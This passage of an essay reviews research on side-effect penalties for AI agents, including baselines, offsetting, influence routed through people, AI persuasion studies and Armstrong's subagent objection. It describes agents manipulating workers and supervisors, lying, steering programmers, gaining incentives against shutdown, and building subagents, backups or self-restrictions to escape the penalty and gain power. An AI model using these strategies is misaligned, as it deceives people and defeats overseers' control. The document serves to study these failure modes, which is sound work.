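Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, because in each case the agent undoes its own change to the world. People want the agent to close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but they don't want it to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task.

The stakes are higher when an AI develops a cure for cancer. Suppose that 1,000 people a day would have died if the AI had done nothing, and that with the cure only 900 do. If the penalty measures the change in the death rate, the AI can keep its reward for finding the cure and then lower its penalty by causing another 100 deaths a day. Tracking which people die doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could then get closest to the baseline by withholding the cure, which is the same as putting the vase back on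 the belt.

The stepwise baseline prevents this, but it also removes the agent's reason to close the door. A penalty based only on the size of the deviation cannot distinguish the two cases, because the agent caused both deviations and could reverse both.

Krakovna proposed leaving the distinction to the task reward. The agent would earn a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt. If that reward is larger than the penalty for keeping the vase, the agent has no reason to break it. Krakovna argued that this is reasonable to ask of designers, because a task reward is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve, even if it can't list everything the agent should avoid.

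Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. First, a reward large enough to protect the result might be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come with it. Second, many tasks have no single state that counts as finished. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after the task is done has a new reason to avoid being shut down. The third objection is especially awkward because this incentive would bring back a problem that researchers designed AUP to avoid.

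It is also doubtful that designers could write such a reward for an ambitious task. On AXRP, Filan asked how anybody could specify all the good consequences of a cancer cure, such as people living longer and doing things with the extra years. Krakovna agreed this was difficult and wasn't sure it was feasible. She thought the penalty might need some information about human preferences.

She also suggested a hybrid of the two baselines, in which the inaction baseline runs from the start but restarts from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. On the way to the store, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline still has the door closed and the agent has a reason to close it. On the belt, the agent earns its reward when it saves the vase, so the baseline restarts with the vase safe and the agent has nothing to offset. The designers would still need rollouts at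 each restart to catch harm already on its way. The hybrid also depends on rewards being rare. If the agent earned a little for every step toward the store, the baseline would restart each time, and the agent would again leave the door open.

Lindner and colleagues proposed using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects, to decide which effects the agent may offset. For a task with a clear goal state, the designers would find that state in the graph and follow the arrows leading out of it. The agent must leave alone anything they reach, because it is a consequence of the finished task, but may offset everything else. For example, an arrow runs from the cure to the patients' survival, so the agent may not reverse that. It may close the open door, because the door was already open before the agent reached the store and so isn't an effect of getting there.

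This matches what people want in both cases, and designers don't have to list the good consequences. It does require a causal graph of everything relevant, and Lindner and colleagues left tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem. The causal rule also has trouble when a finished task has bad consequences. Krakovna mentioned on AXRP an agent that builds a nuclear power plant, which then causes pollution. People would want the agent to clean that up, but an arrow runs from the working plant to the pollution, just as one runs from the cure to the survivors. The rule would protect the pollution as well as the survivors, because it identifies which effects come from the goal but not which of them are good. Yudkowsky's pink nanomachines raised the same difficulty, since they too followed from the finished task.

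### Limited horizons and recent work

By 2021, Krakovna found all the existing baselines unsatisfying and thought there might be no elegant answer. She was more confident about the deviation measure, telling AXRP that she would be surprised if the best one didn't involve the agent's available options in some way, as relative reachability and AUP both do. The patches therefore seem to have converged on a kind of deviation measure while switching back and forth between baselines. The box world results also support this, since both of the better measures passed with every baseline.

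She also saw a practical problem with going back to the inaction baseline. If an agent runs for years, the world in which it never acted diverges further and further from the real one, and the comparison stops being useful. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, added that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on those changes.

Naiff and Goel discussed a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing for those τ steps. A trip to the store fits into this window, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The comparison also covers the landing after a jump, because it includes everything the agent plans to do within the window. Unwanted offsetting can still happen inside the window, but they thought short-term offsetting might not be too bad.

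Harm that arrives after the window is again unpenalized, as it was with a comparison at one fixed time. In the tank example, the agent would set the timer for τ + 1 steps. Designers can make the window longer, but then the agent has a reason to undo older changes. The window's length determines how much of each fault remains, and the best length depends on how slowly harm develops in the task. The compromise also fails in the moving car example, because doing nothing for τ steps still leads to a crash.

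*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), the most recent descendant of AUP, also leaves the choice of baseline to the designers. It compares each action that an AI agent proposes with a designated cautious action, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody else. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score both actions, and the penalty is the total difference between the two actions' scores. There is no separate rollout, so a delayed effect counts only if an overseer predicts it and reflects it in the score. When the penalty is strong enough, the agent always takes the cautious action, so the agent is safe only if that action is. Doing nothing is unsafe in a moving car, for example, so the designers would have to choose a different cautious action.

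## Effects routed through people

Whoever chooses a baseline also has to decide what people do in it. People react to an agent by copying it, doing what it asks and planning around what it has done. In 2018, before he proposed attainable utility preservation, Turner concluded that a penalty on effects goes wrong whether or not it counts these reactions, which he took at the time as strong evidence that impact has no simple core. *Towards a New Impact Measure* restates the dilemma. The agent gains by stopping other people from causing effects if the penalty counts everything that happens, and by getting them to do the harmful part if the penalty leaves out what they do.

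### The dilemma at the tank

Suppose the agent from the tank example shares its yard with a worker. If the agent pumps the dirty water through the filter, the worker will see the pump running and use it to wash down a truck, which does 2 units of harm to the river. This harm counts against the agent even under the inaction baseline, because the worker wouldn't have washed the truck if the agent had stayed idle. The agent can lock the worker out of the yard, which takes time and lowers its task reward by half a point. It can also leave the pump off and persuade the worker to open the valve. The numbers are again invented, and β is 1.

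| Plan | Task reward | Harm by the agent | Harm by the worker | Score if all harm counts | Score if only the agent's harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the water | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Filter the water and lock the worker out | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Persuade the worker to open the valve | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The designers want the first plan, but the agent doesn't choose it under either penalty. It locks the worker out when the penalty counts all harm, and persuades the worker when the penalty counts only harm the agent itself causes.

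A commenter on Turner's original post doubted the first half of the dilemma, arguing that confining people is also a large effect, so penalizing it might lead the agent to leave them alone. In the example, this works if locking the worker out counts as more than 1.5 units of change, because filtering the water then scores highest, at 3. But the agent could choose a gentler method, such as telling the worker that the pump is unsafe to touch. The penalty would have to count that lie as a large effect too.

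Turner reached the dilemma by trying to penalize the agent only for its own effects. His first version compared what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it does nothing. This penalizes the agent for other people's reactions, because people behave differently around an idle agent. In his second version, people in the idle world behave as if they had seen the agent carry out its plan, so their reactions appear in both worlds and cancel out. But if the agent pushes a vase to where a person can reach it and the person decides to break it, the agent is still penalized for that decision, because in the idle world the vase never moved and the person can't break it.

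The third version compares the plan up to and including each action with the plan up to the previous action, and it penalizes only effects that also occur in the final outcome. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it receives no penalty. Turner thought this version finally separated the agent's effects from other people's. For the same reason, it does not penalize the agent for manipulating somebody.

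The choice of baseline involves a similar tradeoff. With an inaction baseline, the penalty includes whatever a manipulated person does later, but it encourages offsetting. A stepwise baseline doesn't encourage offsetting, but by the time the worker opens the valve, the agent's request is already part of the baseline, so the penalty doesn't include the valve opening. Rollouts can include it when the agent makes the request, but only if the simulation correctly predicts how the worker will respond.

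### Steering the people in charge

The simplest way for an agent to cause an effect through someone else is to pay or persuade a bystander, and the AI in Yudkowsky's heroin story tries both. An agent may gain even more by influencing the people who run it.

Under an inaction baseline, the penalty also counts changes in the programmers' behavior. If the agent succeeds, they celebrate, publish the result and plan the next project, none of which would have happened if it had done nothing. Yudkowsky therefore imagined an AI editing its programmers so that they act as if it had done nothing. Turner noticed that if a new AI does nothing, people will probably decide that the design has failed and try a different one. An agent that held its programmers to the baseline would thus make them build a replacement, which might behave in ways nobody has worked out. Even calculating this baseline is difficult,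 because a similar replacement would be making the same calculation about its own successor.

An agent can also influence which task it gets next. In one test case, a system receives one task a day from a supervisor. One evening, it works out that tomorrow's task will be to cause a new ice age. Suppose every completed task earns 10 points, causing an ice age carries a penalty of 50, and setting the table for lunch carries a penalty of 1. If the supervisor asks for the ice age, the system does nothing and scores 0. If it spends the evening persuading the supervisor to have it set the table instead, it scores 9.

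In this case, the penalty stops the system from bringing on an ice age, but it also gives the system a reason to influence what its supervisor asks for. Some people might welcome that in a product for users who aren't trusted with the climate. It would be a serious fault in a system working for a trusted supervisor, who might have good grounds for a drastic request. The incentive disappears if the system's objective covers only its current task, but then the system also has no reason to prepare for later ones.

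Exemptions create a similar incentive. If programmers can approve certain consequences in advance, each approval removes part of the penalty, so the agent benefits from getting more approvals. Yudkowsky pointed out that it might get them by searching for harmful consequences that the programmers are likely to approve by mistake, without needing to manipulate anybody.

### Which reactions belong to the task

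Designers need to exempt some effects from the penalty, because people react to many useful tasks. For example, owners react when they find their cars painted pink. But Yudkowsky's example of pink nanomachines showed that exempting every consequence of the finished task allows too much.

People make that exemption easier to exploit. Suppose a second tank is next on the agent's list. The agent tells the worker that the river outlet will be free for the second tank once the first is empty. The worker sees that the first tank is empty and drains the second into the river. The pollution results from the finished task through the worker's decision, just as the owners' reactions result from the pink paint, so a rule based only on cause and effect exempts both.

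People approve of a cancer cure's effects but not of radioactivity from the nuclear plant in Yudkowsky's example. The size of the reaction doesn't separate the two cases, because the cure has enormous effects on hospitals' incomes and the world's population, while the plant might release only a little radioactivity.

In a case from Armstrong and Levinstein, it is uncertain what the AI should do. It makes breakfast for a swing voter who will decide an election. Without the AI, the voter would eat apricots and vote for Alice. The voter would prefer biscuits, but would vote for Bob after eating them. Armstrong and Levinstein thought the AI should serve the biscuits. Most side-effect penalties would lead it to serve apricots, because a different winner is a large departure from the baseline. Serving apricots is also defensible, since an AI that is free to tip close contests could end up deciding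 many of them. Whether the biscuits are acceptable depends on what people think an AI cook owes to voters and elections, and a formula for low impact doesn't include that.

A side-effect penalty might work even if designers have to specify some human values. Yudkowsky suggested that a normal task may have only a few good consequences that designers need to exempt. For a cancer cure, they could exempt people noticing that they feel healthier and a larger population using more resources, then penalize all other effects. That list is much shorter than a list of every possible harm. But the agent could still cause harm through any exempted effect, so each exemption has to be narrow.

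### Dividing up responsibility

When an effect has several causes, people assign responsibility for it, and a penalty could try to do the same. A commenter on Armstrong's analysis of these penalties described a couple whose son breaks a vase while walking around. Who is responsible depends on the son's age and many other things, and people have complicated rules for deciding. The commenter thought that a reliable penalty for complex settings would need to include this kind of specific knowledge.

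Turner guessed in 2018 that a simpler answer, if there was one, might use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each participant's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. If harm occurs only when both the agent and the worker play their part, this rule makes each responsible for half.

At the tank, the penalty would then count 1 of the truck's 2 units and 4 of the valve's 8 against the agent. Filtering the water scores 4, filtering and locking the worker out scores 4.5, and persuading the worker scores 5. Splitting the responsibility weakens both incentives, but the agent would still persuade the worker, or lock the worker out if the worker refused to listen.

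No other fixed share works with these numbers. The agent leaves the worker alone only if the penalty counts at most a quarter of the worker's harm, but it prefers filtering to persuasion only if the penalty counts at least two thirds. The designers would have to penalize it lightly for the truck, which it did not ask anyone to wash, and heavily for the valve. Turner had run into the same obstacle when he asked how a penalty could distinguish, without using human values, between an agent that makes someone break a vase at gunpoint and an agent whose action leads someone to break one for their own reasons. He became less hopeful about finding a concise solution that avoids difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

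### Measuring abilities instead of effects

Turner later dropped the question of responsibility, telling the commenter who had described Carl that it is a red herring in impact measurement and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. His reason was that attainable utility preservation redefines impact as a change in what the agent could achieve, so nobody has to work out who caused what.

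This does deal with some kinds of manipulation. Suppose some of the other goals in the penalty require a clean river. Once the worker opens the valve, the agent can no longer achieve them, so its penalty is about as large as if it had opened the valve itself, as long as the rollout predicts what the worker will do. Gaining lasting control over the worker would also be penalized, because an obedient helper is useful for almost any goal. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also gives a version of the off-switch case in which a person controls the switch, and there too the penalty for disabling it is larger than the most the agent could gain.

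Washing the truck also dirties the river, which reduces the agent's ability to achieve the clean-river goals no matter who does the washing. The agent therefore still has a reason to stop the worker. Locking the worker out counts toward the penalty only as far as it changes what the agent can achieve, and the worker's freedom to walk around the yard may contribute very little to that. Turner's final formula penalizes only gains in the agent's ability to do its own task, so damage to the river doesn't count at all. Under this formula, the agent no longer has any reason to lock the worker out, but the damage also gives it no reason to keep the worker away from the valve.

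Designers could try measuring what people can achieve as well. But if the penalty counted both gains and losses, the agent would have a reason to keep the people around it from becoming too capable.

### Removing the reason to influence people

Instead of penalizing influence, designers can try to make it useless to the agent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. In a causal diagram, an agent has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove the path by scoring each action a as

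U(a, Z₀)

U is the total reward, and Z₀ is the state the delicate part of the world would have been in if the agent had taken a default action. The agent may change people's actual beliefs or decisions, but its score uses the ones that would have existed under the default action.

In the first test, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The modified agent's training scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the change even though it has no reason to cause it.

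In the tank example, the designers would treat the worker's decisions as delicate. By default, the worker never touches the valve, so persuading the worker scores 0, as if the tank had stayed full. The worker also doesn't wash the truck by default, so the agent loses no points if the worker does wash it. If the designers still penalize the agent's own harm, filtering the water scores 5 and locking the worker out scores 4.5, so the agent filters the water and leaves the worker alone. It avoids both halves of the dilemma because neither the worker's help nor the worker's mistakes change its score.

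But the truck still gets washed into the river. The method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Their second test shows what happens without it. A simulated service recommends articles to ten types of user, who are assumed to become more interested in any topic they see. Training repeatedly copies the most successful recommenders, which rewards them for making users more predictable. When the researchers treated users' tastes as delicate, those tastes drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But tastes also drifted when the recommendations were random, and an accurate recommender speeds up the drift whatever its incentives.

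The method also removes the benefit of ordinary cooperation. Suppose the filter needs changing every hour and the worker would gladly do it if asked. By default nobody asks, so the agent has to plan as if the filter will clog. The designers could exempt requests about filters, but they would again be deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. They also note that, for effects lasting more than one step, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much of an effect travels along each path. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions, and a simulator of people would be hard to build.

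### Penalizing false beliefs

In a narrower proposal, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (*Epistemic Side Effects*, 2023) define an epistemic side effect as a change in what people know or believe that the agent's objective doesn't mention. An agent can cause one without communicating, for example by moving the dishes to another cupboard.

Their method builds on Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, who reward an agent for how well others can expect to do after it has acted. Klassen and colleagues added the fact that people can't see everything. When the robot finishes, it receives an additional reward proportional to

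E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the true final state, h is what the person has observed, and V is the total reward the person can expect if they act on those observations. The average is over the different things the person might want to do. If someone has moved the dishes, the person looks in the old place first, and V falls.

The test used a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person then comes in. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. The table shows how much worse off the robot's actions left the person, who loses 1 point for each extra step.

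| What happens | Robot allows for what the person can see | Robot considers only its task | Robot assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot puts items away; person wants the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Robot puts items away; person wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Person wants the dishes but will check only one cupboard | 0 | Person never finds them | 0 |
| A "wet floor" sign is in the robot's way | 0 | −10 | −10 |
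| Expired food is in an open cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The robot that allowed for the person's limited view put everything back, walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. It performed perfectly, but the researchers had written the person's possible behaviors by hand and given them to the robot. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't directly penalize false beliefs. A false belief matters only if it makes the person worse off by their own measure.

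This can still fail in the tank example. Suppose the worker's measure includes going home early but not the state of the river. Persuading the worker to open the valve then makes the worker better off by that measure, and the robot would earn extra reward for it.

A direct penalty for false beliefs would discourage the agent from lying about the pump, but not from truthfully telling the worker that opening the valve means finishing two hours early. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that most persuasion works like this. The easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them the evidence, and an AI could become far better than any human at finding such offers. An offer that benefits both parties can still harm others, such as people living downstream. The expired food in the kitchen also causes harm through a true belief,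 because the person correctly believes that there is food in the cupboard.

Requiring honesty still rules out a lot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the models were allowed to lie, they could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A rule against falsehood therefore helps most when the agent's plan requires somebody to believe something false, which opening a valve does not.

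### How persuasive AI systems are now

The incentive to act through people matters more if people usually comply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

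The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after a chance to practice against the AI and study its answers, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

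The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A penalty for false beliefs therefore can't depend on the people involved noticing them.

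The fourth experiment is closer to the tank example because it measured what people did. People talked to the AI or to a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

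Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody to sit through an open argument.

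In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) judges that AI systems probably don't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion there.

This is more reassuring about elections than about side-effect penalties. To change an election, an AI has to shift many people's views and keep them shifted until they vote. The agent at the tank only needs one worker to turn one valve, even if the worker regrets it the next day. The agent can ask openly, since workers expect requests from the system that runs the site, though an open request leaves a record that a supervisor can read.

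Asking can be worthwhile even if the agent isn't very persuasive. Suppose the penalty counts only the agent's own harm, and that a refusal loses the agent half a point in wasted time before it turns to the filter. The agent scores 9 if the worker agrees and 4.5 if not, compared with 5 for filtering immediately, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a yes is above one in nine. In the policy experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Agreeing with a proposal in a survey is much easier than polluting a river, so the worker's chance of agreeing could be far lower. But if these figures were even roughly right for the worker, an agent only as persuasive as a human would ask, and a more persuasive one would succeed more often.

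## Building another agent to escape the penalty

An agent that builds a machine to open the valve doesn't need a worker to agree to open it, and can decide in advance exactly how the machine will behave. Such machines, or subagents, are the hardest known test of the view that patches converge. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can escape the penalty if a subagent does the work while the agent's own abilities stay the same.

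Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in a series of posts and combined them in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). Turner, whose measure Armstrong was criticizing, called the objection the main open challenge in impact measurement.

### The short corridor

Armstrong's example is a grid world with a blue button and a red button. The agent's task gives 1 point the first time any robot moves onto the blue button. The penalty is based on one other goal, which gives 1 point the first time any robot moves onto the red button. The red button could stand for something dangerous, such as a chance to escape a sealed environment.

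A reward that arrives n turns from now is worth γⁿ. The agent starts 8 moves from the red button, so its ability to achieve the red goal is γ⁸, or 0.923 if γ = 0.99. Suppose for now that the penalty counts only gains in this ability over the inaction baseline. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the baseline value stays at γ⁸. The agent therefore incurs a penalty whenever it is fewer than 8 moves from the red button.

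A short corridor leads to the blue button in 9 moves, but it passes the square next to the red button. From there the agent could press the red button in one move, so its ability rises to 0.99. With a scale of 1 and the same discounting, the penalties on the way to that square add up to about 0.25. A winding corridor takes 28 moves and never brings the agent closer than 8 moves to the red button. The agent does better by taking the winding corridor, so the penalty works as intended here.

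But the parts for a second robot are lying next to the agent. The agent can stay where it is, assemble this subagent and send it down the short corridor.

| Plan | Turns until the blue button is pressed | Task reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.914 | At least 0.25 | At most 0.66 |
| Agent takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.755 | 0 | 0.755 |
| Agent builds a subagent in 5 turns | 14 | 0.869 | 0 | 0.869 |
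| Agent builds a subagent in 18 turns | 27 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |

If building a subagent takes k turns, the agent earns γ^(k+9), compared with γ²⁸ for taking the winding corridor. Building is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

The subagent passes right next to the red button without raising the penalty, because the formula measures how soon the agent could get the button pressed, and the agent is still 8 moves away. This works only if the agent can't control the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent's ability to get the button pressed would rise to 0.99, as if the agent were standing there itself. So the agent writes the subagent's program early, makes it hard to change, and attaches the legs last.

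The penalty still limits what the subagent can do. If the subagent were going to press the red button, the agent could achieve the red goal just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. But the penalty now restricts only pressing the button, which is weaker than restricting the power to press it. The subagent can sometimes get around even this weaker restriction. Suppose the red goal gives a reward only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can cross the button and pause there for one extra turn. The agent can't use this trick itself, because the formula calculates its ability as if it were trying to earn the red reward, in which case it would skip the extra turn.

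### Doing nothing after the subagent is built

Building a subagent lets an agent escape the penalty more completely under the stepwise inaction baseline. That baseline compares the agent's last action with a no-op, so the penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this holds for every deviation measure, at least in a world without chance. Once the agent has built the subagent, it can do nothing forever, so the only penalties it incurs are those for building the subagent.

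Armstrong showed what this allows in another grid world, where a robot that reaches a teleporter can then go anywhere, including to a red button it can't reach any other way. The agent starts two moves from a teleporter, and a strong penalty keeps it two moves from the nearest one, so it zigzags toward the blue button. It can also build a subagent to one side without changing its own distance from any teleporter, and then stop. The subagent walks to a teleporter and teleports to the blue button. The subagent gains the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent, and the agent incurs no penalty.

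Adding more goals to the penalty doesn't necessarily help. For each goal R, AUP calculates the most the agent could earn if it pursued R from the next turn on. The agent can therefore program the subagent to take itself apart if the agent starts pursuing R on the next turn, and otherwise to get on with the task. Then

Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

for every R, where ∅ is the no-op, and building the subagent incurs no penalty. The agent never does start pursuing R, so the subagent never has to take itself apart.

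This proof assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action and that the subagent can tell which policy the agent is following. A real project would take many steps, any of which might change what the agent could achieve. Armstrong admitted that this was the part of his argument most open to criticism, but argued that a superintelligent agent could probably manage it in most situations, since nobody had proved it impossible and he had found ways to do it in simple ones.

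Inaction rollouts, which simulate delayed effects, restore some of the restrictions. The agent does nothing in both the simulation and reality, so the subagent can't behave well in one and badly in the other. From the moment the agent builds the subagent, the result is much like an inaction baseline.

*(In)action rollouts* explains that rollouts with any other policy can fail. Suppose the simulation has the agent perform routine safety checks, while the baseline still replaces its last action with a no-op. The agent programs the subagent to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent performs the checks, and to do as it likes otherwise. The agent then skips the checks, so the subagent preserves those abilities only in the simulation used to calculate the penalty.

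A commenter asked how the subagent would know early enough which world it was in. Armstrong answered that the agent could signal this with a tiny action that the simulated policy wouldn't include. He proposed using the same policy for the baseline and the rollout, which again gives something close to an inaction baseline. Simulating the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, has a similar effect because the agent actually follows that policy.

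### Losing power and gaining power

Even the plain inaction baseline stops only one kind of change. In another version of the grid world, the agent starts 15 moves from the red button and has the only pair of legs. If it gives them to an independent subagent, its ability to achieve the red goal falls from γ¹⁵, or 0.86, to 0. A penalty on losses would count the whole drop. The agent can give up its legs without this penalty only if the subagent would go to the red button when ordered, in which case the two together keep the ability.

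An agent and its subagent can together do at least as much as the agent can alone. A penalty that keeps the agent's ability from falling below some level therefore does the same for the pair, but a limit on how much the agent can do doesn't limit the pair. If the penalty counts only gains, the subagent can even take the agent apart, leaving the agent with hardly any measured power.

The table below lists Armstrong's results for three penalties. The last row covers the older method of comparing a huge number of measurements of the world.

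| Penalty | What it counts | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does the subagent defeat the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | Does it under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Gains and losses of ability | Probably | Yes | Mostly |
| Many measurements | Changes in the world itself | Yes | Yes | No |

*Subagents and impact measures* notes that AUP does worse than relative reachability because it counts gains, not because it uses goals instead of states. A subagent working around AUP has to satisfy both halves of the penalty, which Armstrong thought quite feasible. He compared it to somebody who keeps little cash but carries a bank card, so they can always get more.

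"No" in the table means only that a subagent doesn't weaken the penalty further. Relative reachability was never meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and a takeover that left the agent able to reach every state would incur no penalty even without a subagent. By contrast, the last of Turner's four repairs counts only gains, the half of the penalty that subagents defeat, so its protection has to come from his choice of which goal to measure.

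### An agent that ties its own hands

The agent can also escape the penalty without a subagent if it can lock its legs so that it can't turn while walking. It can then walk straight down the short corridor, because it can't turn toward the red button even on the square next to it. Armstrong compared this with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them.

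These penalties depend on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions. It can still carry out its plan, because it gives up only options it would not have used. Under a penalty on losses of power, a crude lock would be heavily penalized, because the agent could no longer reach the red button at all. A subagent can restrict the agent much more precisely, for example by letting it reach the button in exactly 8 turns.

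In the extreme case, the agent builds a more powerful system and stays sealed inside it. The outer system is committed to obeying any command from the agent, but the agent never gives one. The penalty still applies to the agent, while the outer system pursues the same task with fewer restrictions.

A patch against building robots would still allow the leg lock, and a patch against leg locks would leave other ways for the agent to commit itself. The fault lies in measuring power by the agent's own options. Turner expected the patches to converge on that idea, so the result is more serious for the convergence view than an ordinary loophole.

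### Two agents that each count as harmless

An older problem with second agents also affects penalties on actual changes. Arbital's *Low impact* credits Armstrong with noticing it. Suppose designers give two AI systems the same task, and each will take over if the other fails. Each works out that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same things in its place, so it counts its own effect as almost zero.

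In the tank example, both agents might be ready to open the valve. If either does nothing, the other pollutes the river, causing the same 8 units of harm. Each agent's inaction baseline includes that pollution, so neither incurs a penalty.

An agent could also create this situation itself by building a backup during one task. The backup would carry out the same steps as the agent, so it doesn't seem to change anything. By the next task, each can treat the other as part of the baseline. An inaction baseline that runs from before the agent's first action would exclude the backup, but one that restarts after each task, as in the hybrid Krakovna suggested, would include it.

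Designers could make the agent count the backup's effects on later tasks. Yudkowsky pointed out that the agent would then be reducing its impact across tasks, and would again have incentives to install weather control and to steer its programmers.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. At the tank, each agent would then plan as if the other were switched off, and opening the valve would count as the full 8 units. Armstrong and Levinstein also described a constructive use for this indifference, in which two AIs aim a laser to deflect an asteroid. One works out the horizontal aim and the other the vertical aim. Each assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to change very little. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

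Armstrong later described a critical flaw in this scheme in *high impact from low impact continued*. One of the AIs could build a robot that outputs the right coordinates if the other AI is off and does something else if it is on. The AI's low-impact goal covers only the case where the other AI is off, so it does nothing to make the robot safe when the other AI is on, as it actually is. This is the same trick as the subagent that behaves well only in the world the penalty measures, used here to get around a patch for the problem of multiple agents.

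It may be hard to fix this by forbidding programs with such artificial conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to exclude a similar rule, under which nothing happens if the AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on, but they found no easy way to separate unnatural rules of this kind from natural ones.

### The rolling boulder

Another obvious repair is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. The penalty would then count the subagent's ability to press the red button, which is 0.99 when the subagent is next to the button. But designers would first have to define what a subagent is.

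Armstrong objected that the subagent could be replaced by a boulder that the agent sets rolling toward the blue button. As the boulder passes the red button, there is no sensible way to calculate what would happen if it decided to go south, because its momentum makes that impossible. A robot with a fixed program can't go south either, since the laws of physics determine its path just as they determine the boulder's. Armstrong considered identifying subagents an unsolved problem and suspected that it was unsolvable.

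Designers could avoid having to define a subagent by counting what everything around the agent can achieve. But the formula would treat a person who has learned to do something new the same as a subagent, so the agent would again have a reason to hold people back.

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought that designers could catch subagents without defining them, by including a goal that rewards reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. The designers would only have to recognize that starting state. In Armstrong's example, the world stays in that state if the agent does nothing and there is no subagent. If there is a subagent, the world soon leaves that state, and an inaction rollout shows the difference.

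Armstrong replied that penalizing the agent for building a subagent isn't enough. Designers want the agent to do something useful, so they set the penalty's scale low enough to allow some impact. A subagent can control its effects on the other goals very precisely, so building one might incur less penalty than any safe and useful plan. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters and added that inaction rollouts could make building a subagent more attractive. With these rollouts, an agent driving on a winding road is penalized for each turn of the wheel because the turn prevents a crash. The agent avoids those repeated penalties if it leaves the driving to a subagent.

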